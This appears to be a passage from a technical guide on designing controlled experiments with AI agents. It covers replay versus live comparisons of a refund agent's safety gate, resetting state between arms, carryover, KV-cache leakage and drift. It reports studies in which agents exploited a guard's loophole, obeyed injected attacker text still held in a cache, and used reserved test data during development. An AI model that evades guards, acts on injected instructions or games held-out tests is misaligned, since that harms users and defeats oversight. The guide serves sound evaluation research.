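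Answer quality hardly differed, at 6.30 out of 8 for the original and 6.32 for the last version. The cost per answer fell by 30%, 34% and 58% under the three sets of rules. Cochran had predicted a saving only where the software loaded the whole index into the prompt, because in a pilot the agent never opened the index otherwise. The quality scores come from a single AI judge, which agreed with a human rater far less often than the study's plan required.

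The byte-for-byte check rules out differences in each page's main text, but it did not cover the header, where Cochran put the one-line summaries. An agent that opened a page could therefore read slightly more in the later versions than in the original.

The agent also chose its own steps in each run, so random variation remained, and Cochran could only average over it. Frozen outputs would not have worked here because the index, the summaries and the search tool can all affect which page the agent opens first, so there are no earlier steps to record and share between arms.

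### Replaying a run up to the change

Liao and colleagues built StateGuard, a model that watches a data-analysis agent and points out results that are no longer valid. To create training examples of analyses that go wrong, they replayed a recorded successful run up to a chosen step, replaced the agent's action there with a flawed one and let both models continue live. They disqualified a branch if any model call before that step did not exactly match the recording.

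The shop could use the same rule, with the gate's decision in place of the flawed action. But it should not copy StateGuard's filter that kept only the runs in which the agent completed its task. That filter makes sense for training examples, but in an experiment it would hide every case in which the gate caused the task to fail. The experimenter can reject a pair only because of something that happened before the arms separated.

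In Liao and colleagues' evaluation of StateGuard, the arms shared less than the branches in its training data did. The agent had the same tasks, files and prompts with and without StateGuard, but it generated its steps anew in each arm. On two of the three benchmarks, the agent with StateGuard also had a higher step limit (15 instead of 10, and 60 instead of 50). Between 79% and 90% of those runs stayed within the lower limit, so the extra steps probably explain at most part of the gain.

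A deterministic simulator always gives the same result from the same starting state and commands, which allows a more direct test of whether the saved state is complete. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduced Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which an agent places a ball and sees what the ball sets in motion. Interphyre saves the full physics state as an unchangeable snapshot, then restores it into one branch unaltered and into another with a single change.

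With a fixed random seed, Interphyre's replays are bit-for-bit identical. This requires the snapshot to include counters of how long objects have been touching, which a programmer could easily overlook. The refund agent might have similar counters, such as the number of times it has retried a call. A branch that restarted its retry counter at zero could make an extra attempt unrelated to the gate.

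*RESCUE* requires this kind of replay as a check. With random disturbances switched off, a restored run must reproduce the original continuation before the researchers interpret any of the branches.

A language model may not write the same words twice, so the experimenter may have to check the state of the system instead. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) replays the recorded events without asking the model to generate them again, and requires the rebuilt state to have the same hash as the original. The experimenter can then start a new branch with one declared change, such as a different mode for a guard. According to the paper, a branch doesn't prove cause and effect by itself, so the experimenter must still report how often they repeated each branch and what else could explain the difference.

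Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used replay to find out which documents a search agent needed. Their agent, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 questions and could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. For every document the agent had read, they reused the logged steps up to that point, deleted the document from the search results and reran the rest of the search.

One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One page identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party, and the agent needed her name for its next search. In 35.7% of 23,322 observations, removing a document made the search worse even though the document did not help a separate model answer the question directly.

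Deleting a document also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining documents up the list. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared the original run with a new one, so running the search again could have changed some results by itself. They set the temperature to 0 but acknowledge that this doesn't make a model fully deterministic. The typical deletion changed none of their three measures, which suggests that this variation was limited. Repeating the search with nothing deleted would show how large it was.

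### Three arms from a single run

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much specialised tools increase the risk posed by an agent's answers. Its three arms are successive stages of the same run. The agent answers once before using any tools, again after one round in which it may use tools and revise, and a final time after up to four rounds. All three answers come from the same model, prompt and initial set of ideas, so a difference between arms cannot be due to one arm starting with better ideas by chance.

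The later answers had both tools and more time for revision. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues added an arm with the same number of rounds but no tools. They ran this arm separately, and its results were too noisy to use. Compared with the answer given before any tools, the average change in risk score was +0.01, but the changes for individual models ranged from −1.19 to +0.61. Only 811 of the 1,350 attempts produced a valid answer.

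Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that the whole workflow raises the risk, but not that the information from the tools is responsible. In 372 of 861 runs, the agent also requested none of the available tools before its second answer, although it had seen a preview of what they would report.

The arm without tools could have started from the same saved ideas as the other arms. That would have removed the difference in starting points but not the random variation in later revisions. The same design could help if the shop replaced its gate with a reviewer that asks the planner to revise its proposals. The experimenter could score each proposal before and after the review, but would also need a branch in which the planner revises without the reviewer's comments.

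### What a saved record may lack

A text record may not contain everything that affects a model's next step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could not observe their agent's internal reasoning, and some commercial services don't reveal it in full. A service may also keep a cache from earlier calls. The planner's hidden state doesn't matter when the experimenter freezes its proposals, because the planner never runs again. But a planner restored from a text record may lack information it had in the original run. Comparing two restored branches is then better than comparing one with the original run, because both branches lack the same information.

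Tools can also give different answers at different times. A stock level may change between two arms, or a web search may return new pages. The experimenter can replay the recorded answers as long as both arms make the same calls. Once the arms diverge, an agent may make a call that has no recorded answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed index of Wikipedia, which could answer new searches as well as old ones. The shop could similarly give each arm a copy of its order database, but it would have to simulate an outside payment service because it can't copy one.

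Frozen proposals also represent only the model that wrote them. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested guards that check whether the data behind an agent's proposed change is still current, replaying saved and newly collected proposals from several models through each guard. One guard used software to track which version of the data the agent had read, and it let no unsafe change through in any set of proposals. Another relied on the agent to state the version, and it let through more unsafe changes from models that misstated it more often.

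A team that had saved proposals only from a model that rarely made this mistake might have judged the two guards equally good. The shop should therefore record new proposals and run them through both arms whenever it changes its planner, including when the provider updates the model. It can still replay the old proposals to check whether a change to the gate has altered the gate's decisions on them.

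## Why does each arm need fresh state, and in what order should runs happen?

Freezing the planner's proposals gives the gate the same proposal in every arm. But the gate also reads the ledger, and the executor writes to it. If both arms use one ledger, the first arm's payments become part of the history that the gate reads in the second arm. This is carryover, an effect of one run on a later run through state that nobody reset.

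### How the gate gets credit for the ledger

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived. The order exists, is twelve days old and has not been refunded, so the proposed refund passes all three of the shop's rules. If each arm has its own ledger, both arms issue the refund, and the gate's effect on this e-mail is 1 − 1 = 0. If the arms share a ledger and the baseline arm runs first, the baseline arm issues the refund, and the gate then finds it in the ledger and blocks the second proposal as a duplicate. The measured effect is 0 − 1 = −1, although the gate can't detect this kind of fraud.

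The same thing happens with every refund the baseline arm has paid. Suppose 60 of 1,000 proposals are wrongful, and a gate with its own ledger would block 40 of those and 10 legitimate ones. If the gate instead shares the baseline arm's ledger and the baseline arm pays all 1,000 first, the gate blocks all 1,000 as duplicates. It then appears to refuse 940 legitimate refunds instead of 10 and to prevent all 60 wrongful ones instead of 40, so it would look perfect to anyone who counted only wrongful refunds.

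If the arm with the working gate runs first, the result may be correct, because the baseline arm's gate admits everything without checking the ledger. But some executors refuse duplicates themselves. The working gate lets 20 wrongful refunds through, and such an executor would then refuse the same 20 in the baseline arm. The baseline arm would pay only 40 wrongful refunds instead of 60, and the gate would seem to prevent 20 instead of 40. So a shared ledger can make the same gate look better or worse than it is.

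Each arm needs its own identical, writable copy of a state store such as the ledger, because the outcome is what the executor writes to it during the run. All arms share a frozen output, by contrast, and none may change it.

### What has to be reset

The ledger is only one of the places where a run can leave something behind. The table lists the main ones.

| State | How one arm can affect another | How to reset and check it |
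|---|---|---|
| Databases and ledgers | A refund in one arm looks like a duplicate in the other | Load the same snapshot for each run and compare hashes of the contents |
| Agent memory | The planner reads notes from the other arm's run | Restore the recorded memory and look for later entries |
| Working files | The agent finds earlier results, logs or temporary files | Make a new copy and list all files, including those outside the project folder |
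| Containers | Processes, installed software or a shared network connect the runs | Start a new container from the same image and try to pass a marker between containers |
| Credentials and quotas | One arm uses up the permitted calls and the other gets errors | Use separate accounts with equal limits and record what remains at the start |
| Retrieval indexes | A search returns documents that the other arm wrote | Rebuild the index from the same files and compare the results of fixed test searches |
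| Provider's prompt cache | The later run is cheaper and faster | Balance the order of the arms and record the cached tokens on each bill |
| Model's token cache | The model still uses text that the application has deleted | Open a new session or restore a recorded cache |

A new container doesn't guarantee separation. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In the default set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two containers joined the same network. The researchers put three newly generated markers in one container and read all three from the other. When they turned off networking in the receiving container, the transfer failed. It also failed in Harbor, a test system that gives each project its own network.

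Runs can also share state without sharing a network. In one set-up for WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, separate browser sessions may use the same accounts and application database. In the scoring program of SWE-bench Pro, one attempt at a task could overwrite another's files because both used the same workspace. The retail version of τ-bench, a customer service simulation, loads new data for each trial, and the refund experiment should too. The WebArena and SWE-bench Pro examples show how information could cross between runs, but they don't show that any agent used it.

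*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar problem in an evaluation kit for small coding agents. The kit's first version passed all 52 of its own scripted escape tests but had four serious weaknesses. No attack on any of the seven versions broke out of the container, but nine serious attacks succeeded through things the host machine shared with it, such as disk space, the model server and files that the host handled after the agent wrote them. AI agents both wrote and attacked the kit, with a human approving machine use and release, so this isn't an independent security audit. The results still suggest that the experimenter should list what the host shares with each run, as well as what is inside the container.

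### The files that survived a clean start

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) is a first-person account of an autonomous research program that was supposed to recognise songs in live recordings. Meiklejohn abandoned two lines of work after finding serious errors in them, and the project folder was cleared of both. An inventory later found 1,120 generated files from the abandoned work in reusable storage outside that folder.

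A later line of work had already loaded 131 of these files to calculate a numerical cutoff. Removing them changed the cutoff only slightly and made no material difference to the results. But the program had kept no record of where each file came from, so nobody could have known this in advance. Meiklejohn concludes that a purge should include a check that no file derived from the old work remains in shared storage. For the refund agent, this means searching every location the agent can read, not just the folder that the reset script empties.

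Deleting files also doesn't remove what later code has copied from them. The second line of work began while the first was still available for reference, and it kept a rule that treated the first and last ninety seconds of each recording as composed music, although the written method rejected that rule. The experimenter can catch such leftovers by comparing the running configuration with the recorded one.

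The same project shows why access rights have to protect the shared records. A label in a data file marked 25 recordings as reserved for a final test, but nothing prevented the program from opening them, and it used 22 of them during development. Similarly, an agent that is only instructed not to change a frozen proposal or read the other arm's ledger could still do either.

### A clean transcript with an old token cache

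A language model stores intermediate calculations for the tokens it has already read in a key/value (KV) cache, so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again at each step. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps the cache, the model may still respond to the deleted part.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with agents that had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. Before the decision, the agent received a document, tool result or user message that named an attacker as the recipient. The application then rejected that branch of the conversation and removed it from the transcript. One arm kept the session's old cache, while the other used a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. Both arms then received identical tokens for the final decision.

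The experiment tested seven openly available models with three sources for the attacker's text and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 combinations. The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 combinations with the old cache, and in none with the rebuilt cache or after a complete restart. Two models sent the file in all nine of their combinations with the old cache, while three never did. The effect occurred even without a command, in 7 of the 21 combinations where the deleted text only stated a recipient.

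The two caches also differed in length, which could have affected the decision. Zhang and Yang therefore replaced only the attacker's tokens in the old cache with the same number of neutral ones. None of the 25 failures recurred, so the deleted content had caused them. The problem also occurred when LangGraph, a common agent framework, performed the rollback. LangGraph correctly restored its stored conversation, but it doesn't manage the model's cache. Across five models, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 combinations.

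Fresh state matters most for restored runs. Suppose the shop lets the planner continue with the gate on, then deletes that continuation and restarts from the same point with the gate off. If both continuations use the same session, the gate's error message may still influence the planner in the baseline arm. The two prompts would have the same hash, so checking the text would not reveal the problem.

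The finding applies only to software that reuses a session's cache after a rollback. Some serving systems, including vLLM, reuse a cached passage only if the new request contains the same passage, so they can't bring deleted text back. Zhang and Yang don't know how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. Opening a new session for each arm is still a sensible precaution. Frozen proposals avoid the problem for the planner, but a gate that uses a language model still needs a new session.

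### Runs that share a provider's prompt cache

Many providers also keep a prompt cache, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt for a few minutes so later requests can reuse it. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) had to account for this cache when measuring the cost of a coding agent in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*. Writing a token to the cache cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back cost 0.1 times. An arm could therefore look cheap because the cost of filling the cache had been charged to an earlier arm.

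Weinberger and Hozez compared Claude Code, a coding agent, with three versions that used different tools to shorten the agent's context. The analysis covers 2,848 runs in blocks of four, with one run per arm in random order. Each run had a new copy of the project and its own home directory, but runs could still share the provider's cache. The median gap between consecutive runs in a block was 10.8 seconds, and all 2,136 gaps were shorter than the cache's five-minute lifetime, so they had no widely spaced runs to compare with the others.

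They checked for carryover in three ways:

- Each arm had 712 runs, and each position in a block also had 712. The arms were not perfectly balanced within positions, with between 147 and 221 runs for each combination.
- For each tool, they compared the cost difference when it ran before the baseline with the difference when it ran afterwards. None of the three order effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.
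- Later runs in a block wrote 3.7% more tokens to the cache than first runs. If they had been reusing an earlier arm's cache, they should have written fewer.

The second check is only weak evidence that run order didn't matter. The most aggressive tool raised costs by 6.8% overall, by 11.5% when it ran before the baseline and by 4.0% when it ran afterwards. The difference of 7.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 18.0, so the order effect could be larger than the tool's own effect. For the other two tools, the difference went in the opposite direction. Weinberger and Hozez acknowledge that their checks don't prove there was no carryover.

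A prompt cache of this kind should change the cost and speed of a response, not its content. This matters to a safety experiment if the agent has a limit on time or spending, because an arm that starts with a cold cache may reach that limit first. Waiting five minutes between the runs in each block would have added about 178 hours if the blocks ran one at a time. Sending an unscored request before each run is faster, and it ensures that every arm starts with the shared part of the prompt already cached.

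### Starting with a history

A fresh state is an identical copy of a recorded starting state, which need not be empty. The shop's third rule blocks orders that already have a refund. If the ledger started empty, this rule would never apply to a first claim, so the experiment would miss part of what the gate does. Both arms should therefore start with the ledger as it stood when the planner wrote the proposal.

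Restoring a state that contains history can work as well as starting fresh. Zhang and Yang tried three ways of restoring the token cache on the four models that had failed: rebuilding it, cutting it back to the approved part of the conversation, and loading a snapshot from before the rejected branch. All three kept the legitimate conversation, and none led to a wrongful delivery in 36 combinations.

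Some mechanisms work only after they have accumulated history. A limit on refunds per customer needs earlier refunds to count, and a monitor that looks for unusual amounts needs past amounts for comparison. To test such a mechanism, the experimenter can run the agent on an earlier set of e-mails, stop it, and save the ledger, the agent's memory and anything the monitor has learned. Every arm then starts from that snapshot. The baseline arm needs the history too, because the planner may read the same ledger or memory.

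The experimenter must decide whether the gate is on while this history builds up. With the gate off, the ledger will contain wrongful refunds that a working gate would have blocked. A shop considering a new gate should use a history recorded without it, because the gate would start from that state. A shop deciding whether to keep an existing gate should use a history recorded with it.

What the experiment measures also depends on how often the experimenter resets the ledger. Suppose the same customer sends two e-mails about one order. If both arms return to the recorded ledger before each e-mail, the experiment measures the gate's effect on each e-mail separately. If each arm keeps its own running ledger through all 1,000 e-mails, a block on the first claim changes the history for the second. The experiment then measures the gate's later effects too, but the 1,000 e-mails are no longer separate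 comparisons. To repeat it, the shop would have to restart the whole sequence from the original snapshot.

### One episode from start to finish

Wu and colleagues also built a benchmark that tests whether an agent will continue harmful work begun by another agent, and its isolation protocol would suit the refund experiment. Each episode runs in a new container with no external network. The login details for the model provider stay outside the container, and a relay program adds them to the agent's requests. The evaluator replays the earlier agent's completed read-only calls and checks that the results match the frozen ones. It then scores harm from a protected ledger.

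Nguyen's kit adds a check before the start and runs an agent only if eight recorded hashes, covering the container image, code, settings and model files, still match. With these checks and a separate database for each run, an episode of the refund experiment could have nine steps.

1. Compare the hashes of the container image, code, settings and any local model files with the recorded ones, and stop if any differ.
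2. Start a new container with read-only system files, no external network and no access to the program that manages containers.
3. Create a new database for this run and load the recorded ledger into it.
4. Restore the agent's memory and working files, set the recorded date, and open a new session for any model that will run.
5. Hash the ledger, memory and files, and check that they match the other arm's starting state.
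6. Load this arm's copy of the frozen proposal, then run the gate and the executor. In a live comparison, restore the planner as well and let it continue.
7. Record every change to the database in a log that can only be added to and that the agent cannot edit.
8. Score the outcome from the log. Record a crash or a provider error as a failed run, not as a safe one.
9. Copy the log to protected storage, delete the container and the database, and search shared storage for files from the run.

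Before the main experiment, the experimenter should test the isolation by leaving a unique marker in one arm's ledger, memory and files, then searching for it from the other arm. As Nguyen's escape tests showed, passing this test does not prove that the arms are isolated, because it covers only the routes someone thought of.

### Drift and the order of runs

Even with fresh state, two arms that run at different times may run under different conditions. A provider can update a hosted model or change the software that serves it, and the load on its machines varies. The resulting change in behaviour over time is called drift. In *TRACE*, the order of the runs alone made a gate seem to lower a score.

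Nguyen's experiments show a similar risk on machines that the experimenter controls. One agent solved 20 of 30 tasks, and a version with a shorter time limit and more tool calls solved 17. But the two ran in separate sessions under different loads, so Nguyen could not tell whether the changes to the agent or the session caused the difference. In a later test with a smaller model, the unchanged baseline succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, a difference of 1.17 percentage points.

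*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attaching a blank image makes models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusals rose from 12% to 63%. The refusal rates of the four hosted models shifted by up to 3 points when the same arms were run again in a separate job, even though the temperature was 0 both times. A shift of 3 points is small compared with an effect of 51 points, but it could hide or imitate the effect of a gate that stops 3 wrongful refunds in every 100 e-mails. The two jobs ran only days apart, so they provide little evidence about drift over months.

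Zhang and colleagues therefore ran both arms of every comparison at about the same time. In all 127 pairs they recorded, the two arms started within the same second, and their run periods overlapped by a median of 77%. But each arm still sent its own batch of prompts, and the order of the arms was not random. To rule out an effect of this schedule, Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with both arms' requests shuffled into a single batch using a recorded random seed. The results of the two designs agreed for all three models tested.

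Arms that run at the same time can compete for the same quota or slow down a shared server. The alternative is to run them back to back and vary which goes first, which is called counterbalancing. To see what this achieves, let τ be the gate's true effect and δ the change in outcome from running second.

- If the baseline arm runs first, the measured effect is τ + δ.
- If the arm with the working gate runs first, the measured effect is τ − δ.
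- With equal numbers of each order, the average is τ.

The δ cancels only if running second affects both arms equally, and carryover usually affects them unequally. In the shared-ledger example, with an executor that doesn't refuse duplicates, the measured effect is −60 when the baseline arm runs first and −40, the true effect, when it runs second. Running half the e-mails in each order gives −50. Counterbalancing therefore only halves the error from running the baseline arm first, so each arm still needs its own ledger.

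Nguyen tested whether four differences in a coding agent's prompts affected how many tasks it solved. Five arms, including the reference, each ran four times on 231 tasks, for 4,620 jobs in total. For each task and repeat, the five arms ran back to back in counterbalanced order. The experiment took about 21 hours, stopped unexpectedly three times, and shared its graphics processor with another program for most of that time. If each arm had finished all its jobs before the next began, these disturbances could have affected some arms much more than others. Because the arms took turns, they ran under similar conditions. Nguyen detected no difference between the reference and any other arm.

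Similar conditions can still affect the arms differently. Runs in the arm that removed the model's earlier reasoning from its prompts took 137 seconds on average, compared with 78 in the reference arm. They reached the five-minute limit without solving the task 11.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% in the reference arm. The estimated effect of removing the reasoning was −2.1 points, or −1.3 if those runs counted as missing. A gate that makes a slow model call could also cause more timeouts on a busy machine, so the shop should record timeouts separately from the gate's decisions.

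How much the order matters depends on what runs after the arms separate. If the gate consists of written rules and the proposals are frozen, no hosted model runs, so the order should make no difference once each arm has its own ledger and the recorded date. Runs need to be shuffled or counterbalanced if the gate uses a hosted model or if the comparison is live, meaning the planner runs again in both arms. In a live comparison, the shop can randomize the order for each e-mail, save the random seed, and run both arms within a few minutes of each other.

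## What does a comparison with frozen outputs measure, and what does it miss?

In a replay comparison, the arms process the same saved proposals from the planner, so the gate is the only difference between them. The planner never runs again, so the comparison can't measure how it reacts to a denial. A live comparison includes this reaction because the planner keeps acting.

### Two effects of the same gate

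Let Y(g, m) be the outcome for one e-mail when the gate's setting is g and the planner's behaviour is m. The outcome is still 1 for a wrongful refund and 0 for none. The setting g is 1 for the working gate and 0 for a gate that admits everything. The behaviour m is everything the planner does with the e-mail, including any new proposal after a denial. This behaviour may depend on the gate, so M(1) is the planner's behaviour with the gate on and M(0) is its behaviour with the gate off.

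A replay comparison estimates the direct effect, in which the planner's behaviour stays as recorded:

Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

A live comparison estimates the total effect, in which the planner's behaviour can change with the gate:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Suppose the planner handles 100 e-mails with the gate off and proposes 30 wrongful refunds. The gate would block 24 of them. In live operation, the planner retries after some denials, and 5 of the 24 blocked cases still end in a wrongful refund.

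| What happens with the gate on | Cases | Wrongful refunds, gate off | Wrongful refunds, replay | Wrongful refunds, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate admits the first proposal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The gate blocks it and no later attempt succeeds | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| The gate blocks it and a later attempt succeeds | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 6 | 11 |

The replay shows a fall from 30 to 6, which is the direct effect (−24). The live comparison shows a fall from 30 to 11, which is the total effect (−19). Both results are correct, and they differ by 5 because the total effect also includes the effect of the planner's reaction.

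A developer choosing between two versions of the rules needs the replay result, because it depends only on which proposals each version blocks. The replay result also predicts what would happen if every block ended the case and sent it to an employee. A manager deciding whether to switch the gate on, with the agent otherwise unchanged, needs the live result.

The difference of 5 also matters for a third decision, whether to let the planner try again after a denial. Suppose the gate also blocks 6 legitimate refunds because the planner left out the order date, and the planner corrects 4 of them after reading the error message. Replay would show 6 lost refunds, and a live run would show 2. Compared with allowing retries, ending every case at the first denial would prevent 5 more wrongful refunds but lose 4 more legitimate ones.

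A live comparison can also find harm that replay cannot. With frozen proposals, a gate that can only block never adds a wrongful refund, so its effect on each e-mail is −1 or 0. In a live run, the effect can be +1 if the planner reacts to a denial by trying something worse. This may have happened in the four pairs in Huyut's bank where the agent broke a rule only with the reviewer present.

### Which direct effect does replay estimate?

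Statisticians worked out these distinctions for medicine and social science, in a field called causal mediation analysis. A mediator is something through which a treatment affects an outcome. Here, the mediator is the planner's behaviour. Under every definition, a direct effect is the effect the treatment would have if the mediator stayed the same. The definitions differ in what "stayed the same" means, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of work by one of the field's founders.

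*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; from a 2001 conference) explains the two main definitions of a direct effect using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same prescribed amount of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

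The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug this patient takes no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the prescribed amount of aspirin is high enough for the drug to work.

A replay of proposals recorded with the gate off estimates the natural direct effect, because it uses what the planner proposed for each e-mail without the gate. If the experimenter wrote one test proposal and used it for every case, the replay would estimate a controlled direct effect. The two effects can differ for a rule that locks an order after two denials. With the gate off, the planner never receives a denial, so it never makes the repeated attempts that would trigger the rule. A replay of its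 proposals would therefore show no benefit from the lock, but a test with hand-written repeated attempts would show one.

In medicine, the natural direct effect is very hard to measure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. Such a trial measures Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0, M(0)), but calculating the direct effect also requires Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a treated patient whose intermediate result M is what it would have been without treatment.

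Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, proposed a crossover design that can supply the missing outcome. The experimenter observes the mediator under one treatment, then switches the treatment while holding the mediator at the observed value (summarised in Imai 2022, *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*). A replay does this in software by recording the planner's proposal with the gate off, then supplying the same proposal with the gate on.

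The design requires that setting the mediator affects the outcome only through the mediator's value. Imai and colleagues point out that this is difficult with human subjects, who often have to be unaware of the manipulation, and that nobody can set a mediator such as an emotion exactly. An experimenter can easily set a proposal exactly by replaying a saved one. But the requirement would fail if the gate treated a replayed proposal differently from a new one, for example by rejecting it because of an old timestamp.

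The shop should record with the gate off or in observe mode. With the gate on, the record would include the planner's retries after each denial. A baseline arm given this record could pay the original refund and then the retries as well, although a planner whose first refund went through would not have retried.

Pearl explains why the direct effect is useful even when the total effect is available. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly but also prevent some by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise become pregnant, while its direct effect is a more stable biological fact. Similarly, a gate made of written rules treats a given proposal the same way whichever planner wrote it, so the shop can reuse the gate's result for that proposal after changing planners, although a new planner may write a different mix of proposals.

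### What agents do after a block

The figure of 5 in 24 is invented, but *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides some evidence from live runs about what agents do after a denial. It is the first paper from POLIS, a research programme on rules for groups of AI agents. In its main experiment, an agent working for one organisation had a restricted file and a task that needed a specialist. The agent could use a specialist inside the organisation or a more rewarding one outside, who could receive the file only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive content. After a denial, the agent could choose again, up to a limit of six actions. An ordinary program decided whether an action broke the rule.

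Abdullah X tested four models on the same 96 scenarios under six conditions, for 384 episodes per condition. Three conditions only added text to the agent's prompt, and two had a guard that could block actions. The local guard checked each action against the permission currently attached to the file, while the provenance guard checked it against the original restriction and any authorised changes to it.

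| Condition | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no guard | 46 | 332 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Local guard | 22 | 358 |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 367 |

There were no violations under either the detailed rule or the provenance guard, but for different reasons. With the detailed rule, the agents never attempted a forbidden action. With the provenance guard, they did so in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. After the block, 44 of those episodes still finished the task within the rules, and the other 7 did not finish it. A replay would have stopped at the blocks, so it could not have shown that most of these episodes went on to finish the task.

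In this experiment, the local guard blocked something in 32 episodes. Of these, 22 finished safely, but 8, or a quarter, later ended in a violation. A replay would also have missed these violations.

The local guard let through 22 violations, all in the 96 episodes of one scenario type, in which an ordinary change to the file's form could loosen its current permission without lifting the original restriction. The provenance guard let none through in these episodes, but that result is close to guaranteed because the provenance guard and the scoring program both apply the original rule. The more informative finding is that some models used the local guard's weakness without being instructed to look for one. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other 4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none.

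A replay could have made the local guard look nearly perfect. An agent that can send a file freely has little reason to change the file's form first, so a recording made without a guard would probably contain mostly direct transfers, which the local guard blocks. Only 8 of the 22 violations followed a block. In the other 14, the agent found the permitted route without being blocked first, possibly because the prompt had told it which permission the guard would check.

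Abdullah X names several limits. The tasks are small and synthetic, and the scenarios were built so that the local guard could fail. Both the prompts and the enforcement differed between conditions, so the table can't show whether written rules work better than guards in general. It is unclear whether agents would find the same route if the prompt did not describe how the guard works. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The paper concerns multi-agent systems, but only one agent made decisions in this experiment.

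### Rerunning the rest of a run

A live comparison has to rerun every step after the gate's decision, and those steps are partly random. Methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure have the same problem. Two such methods measure total effects. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model choose a step again and measures how the outcomes shift.

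*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how such a measurement can go wrong, using an artificial chain of four steps that each produce a 0 or a 1. Two steps have no connection to the outcome. Another is a retrieval, and the last is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and otherwise outputs the opposite value. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. Both were 1 in the recorded run, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when Mahale redraws one step at random and treats the later steps in one of three ways.

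| Step redrawn | Later steps rerun with new randomness | Later steps rerun with the recorded randomness | Later steps fixed as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unconnected step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second unconnected step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When later steps are rerun with new randomness, the first unconnected step seems to matter as much as the retrieval. Redrawing that step doesn't itself affect the outcome, but the retrieval then runs again and returns 0 half the time. The average outcome therefore falls to 0.5, compared with 1 in the recorded run, which scored that high by chance.

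The shop would make this mistake if it continued a run with the gate on and compared the result with the original recording. It should continue the run from the saved state twice, once with the gate on and once with it off. A placebo branch, which restarts the run with nothing changed, would measure how much of the difference comes from rerunning alone.

Reusing the recorded randomness is harder with a language model than in Mahale's chain. Mahale cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed, so fixing the random seed would not remove the variation. A shop that uses a hosted model usually can't control how requests are grouped, so it has to average over repeated continuations.

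The last column of Mahale's table shows the direct effect, which for the retrieval is half the total effect because the retrieval also changes the tool call. On about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval and the two influences cancel exactly, so the total effect is zero even though the retrieval's direct effect is still 0.25 in size. A gate's total effect could also be zero if the planner got every blocked refund through on a later attempt, so a zero in a live comparison doesn't show that the gate did nothing.

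Opposing effects also make percentages misleading. Mahale had planned to divide the effect that passes through later steps by the total effect, then found an example where this "share" came to 133%. Statisticians had known about the problem since the 1990s. Mahale now calculates a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. The refund example fails this test because its direct effect (24) is larger than its total effect (19). The shop should report the three numbers (24 blocked, 5 lost again, 19 prevented) rather than a percentage.

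Holding later behaviour fixed can also produce a sequence of events that would rarely happen in the live system. In Mahale's chain, when the redrawn retrieval differs from the recorded one, the system would make the recorded tool call only one time in ten. A replay of the refund agent assumes that the planner gives up after a denial. If the live planner almost always tries again, the direct effect is still a fair test of the gate's rules, but a poor forecast of what would happen at the shop. The shop can check this by counting how often the live planner stops after a denial.

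Mahale tested these methods only on artificial chains. The paper includes a pre-registered plan for an experiment on a live system, but Mahale had no suitable system and did not run the experiment.

### AgentSentry's four replays

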